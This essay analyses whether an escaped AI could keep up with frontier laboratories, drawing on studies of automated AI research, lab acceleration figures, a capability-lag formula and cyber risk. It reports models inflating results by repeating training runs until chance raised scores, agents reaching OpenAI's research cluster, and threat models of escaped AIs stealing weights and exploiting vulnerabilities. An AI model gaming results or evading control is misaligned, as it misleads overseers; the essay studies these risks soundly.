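An AI that could make its own discoveries would depend less on others' research. In October, Epoch AI tested whether AI models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the human method, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement. By a more generous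 assessment, Sol's method achieved 35%, but it made training much slower and seems to have been copied from earlier methods.

Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, even though their reasoning had identified this as misleading. In a laboratory, a person can check the work and discard the false improvement. An escaped AI that inflated its results this way might adopt changes that didn't improve it, then base further research on them.

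Epoch AI also tested something closer to the fourth step of the scenario, in which the AI uses other people's discoveries. Two newer models had probably encountered the paper on the human method during training, and showed signs of remembering it. In a separate experiment, Fable 5 was given the paper's text. None of them matched the original result. AI can therefore still fail to turn a published method into a better model, even when it has the instructions.

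In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the main questions of two unpublished papers to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and more money for GPUs. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission, giving one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

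The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They repaired faulty GPU set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The agents failed mainly because of poor judgment. They tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, abandoned those ideas within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their work was not good enough, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

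Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the failures were probably not specific to the original model. They also point out that nobody knows how much of AI development requires open-ended research rather than improving a score someone else chose.

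At the prices Palisade gives for data-centre GPUs, 3,000 GPU-hours would cost roughly $7,500 to $12,000. An escaped AI with an ordinary income could afford many such projects, so money would not have been its main obstacle in either study. But if its research were as poor as the research in these experiments, it would gain very little from the spending.

Similar models are much more productive when they work with people inside a laboratory. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase in May 2026. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they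 produced four times as much with AI as without it, and the company expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

Some of the tasks also had a clear target, such as making a small AI training program run faster, which Anthropic regularly asks its models to do. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic cautions that large training runs will not speed up by anything like 52 times, since the speedup depends on how inefficient the program was to begin with.

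Anthropic's evidence on judgment is more mixed. The company collected 129 cases in which a researcher had made a poor choice, and had its models suggest a next step. Another model, which was shown how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But when the researcher had made a good choice, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time.

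These results are consistent with the failures in the two experiments. AI is excellent at improving a number that somebody has chosen, but less reliable at choosing what to work on or recognising a dead end. In a laboratory, people supply that judgment and the AI does the rest very quickly. An escaped AI would have to work without that judgment or hire people to provide it, so the same model would probably achieve less than it would in a laboratory.

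### How fast the laboratories are moving

The laboratories seem to be speeding up, though estimates of how much vary widely. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic for 11 weeks and concluded that the company was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively credited AI with 80% of the current acceleration. Its estimates of the new pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how it analysed the data, and the main estimate fell to 1.4 times when it included other laboratories' models.

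A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum page, proposes a different explanation. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's acceleration came in late 2025 and was about the same size, so it may be the same one-time gain arriving later. If that is right, the pace has doubled once and there is little reason to expect it to double again soon. METR partly agrees about late 2025, when it thinks factors other than AI assistance probably mattered more.

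Ajeya Cotra is more alarmed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she calculates that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That would be close to foom inside a laboratory. It depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner, the same question about returns that Yudkowsky and his critics argued over.

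OpenAI's figures look even more dramatic at first. They measure "loss", which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

This does not mean that OpenAI's models are becoming more capable seven times as fast. The measure is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely continuations the model is choosing among. If the logarithm is natural, perplexity used to fall by about 2% a year and now falls by about 14%. Kaplan adds that loss describes a model only after the first stage of its training, before it learns to solve problems and carry out tasks. Two broad indices of AI capability show no matching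 break in the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that this may be because models differ in how well they use multiple tokens of output.

The faster fall may also be temporary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up the first stage of training, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. Catching up this way would produce a steep fall for a while without any self-improvement. OpenAI's curve is therefore weaker evidence that AI is speeding up AI research than METR's study of Anthropic, in which METR examined the causes directly but had to leave out much of what it found.

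### What a delay costs

An escaped AI can be the same number of months behind in a slow world and in a fast one, and yet be much weaker by comparison in the fast one. If the frontier's ability doubles every *D* months and the AI is *L* months behind, then the frontier is

*2^(L/D)*

times as capable as the AI. Suppose that the AI is eight months behind. If ability doubles every year, the frontier is 1.6 times as capable. If it doubles every four months, the frontier is four times as capable. Anthropic gives four months as the recent doubling time for the length of tasks that AI can complete. By that measure, when the best AI can do a 16-hour task, the escaped one can do a four-hour task.

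The table applies the same formula to Raschka's two lags and adds a faster pace for comparison.

| How far behind | Ability doubles every year | Every four months | Every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 days | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 2.9 times |
| 177 days | 1.4 times | 2.7 times | 7.5 times |
| 8 months | 1.6 times | 4 times | 16 times |

The task-length figures are a convenient measure of ability, but a fourfold gap in task length may not be a fourfold gap in power. An AI that can do only four-hour tasks might complete a longer one by dividing it up, or fail at it completely. The formula also assumes the lag stays the same when the frontier speeds up, but the lag would grow if only the laboratories had the faster methods. Suppose both start level, and the laboratory's AI doubles in ability every four months while the escaped AI doubles every year. The laboratory's AI would be four times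 as capable after one year and 16 times after two.

Rapid self-improvement inside the laboratories would thus make an escaped copy matter less. In Yudkowsky's argument, rapid improvement lets an unaligned AI outpace everyone else, but here the escaped AI falls behind because the improvement happens on computers it cannot use. Anthropic expects that if AI ever builds its own successors without human help, the pace of progress will depend on the available computing power and on how quickly AI finds more efficient methods. An escaped AI could hardly compete on computing power.

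The conclusion fails if the system improving itself in the laboratory is unaligned. Like a rogue deployment, it would already be inside the data centre, and it would also have the fastest research. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November, points out that each generation of AI shapes the next more as AI does a larger share of the work. Anthropic fears that the occasional misalignment of present models could become more frequent and harder to understand as they build their successors. Kaplan writes that people must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight because of such uncertainties.

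The argument therefore holds only if at least one leading laboratory has an AI that people can trust, or can control well enough to use against the escaped one. Fast progress makes that AI stronger but leaves less time to find out whether people can trust it.

### Why an AI that lags behind might still be dangerous

An AI that trails the laboratories can still cause harm if it is better than the defenses of the machines it attacks, and many of those defenses are poor. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 trails the frontier by six to seven months in cybersecurity, but Bogaart and colleagues report that it produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox web browser in a controlled test by Epoch AI. It did so by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

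Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes the flood of critical software weaknesses made public in October, which people nicknamed "Black October". The specialists who respond to such emergencies were under strain. Lambert thinks the system seems to be working, since more people and money were going into repairs, but he expects the number of discovered weaknesses to take a long time to level off. An escaped AI could do a great deal of damage during that time, even if the laboratories had already surpassed its abilities.

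The lag would also disappear, at least for a while, if the AI stole a laboratory's newest weights. Suppose it did this every eight months while the frontier's capability doubled every four. It would match the frontier after each theft, be half as capable four months later, and be a quarter as capable just before the next theft. So it would spend much of its time closer to the frontier than an AI that relied on open-weight models eight months behind. But it could not learn from the weights alone how the laboratory made them, it might not have the hardware to run a larger model, and a stolen model might not share its goals.

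A laboratory that noticed the first theft would presumably guard its next model better. However, a company can be slow to notice an intrusion even by its own agents, as OpenAI was in July when its agents reached its research cluster.

The defenders may also be slow to use the stronger AI they have. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious weaknesses in important software in the first weeks of its Project Glasswing, and that the main difficulty in defense is now repairing weaknesses fast enough rather than finding them. Somebody has to write and test each repair, then install it on every affected machine. A better model helps with writing and testing, but a hospital may still postpone installation because it cannot switch off its computers that week.

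The gap that matters in an attack is between the escaped AI and the defenses actually in place. Suppose the AI is seven months behind the frontier, and an organisation's defenses reflect what the best AI could do ten months ago. The escaped AI is then three months ahead of those defenses. That makes it 1.2 times as capable as the AI behind them if ability doubles every year, and 1.7 times as capable if ability doubles every four months. Faster progress in the laboratories would therefore put this organisation in greater danger, though it would help one that installed its repairs within a few weeks.
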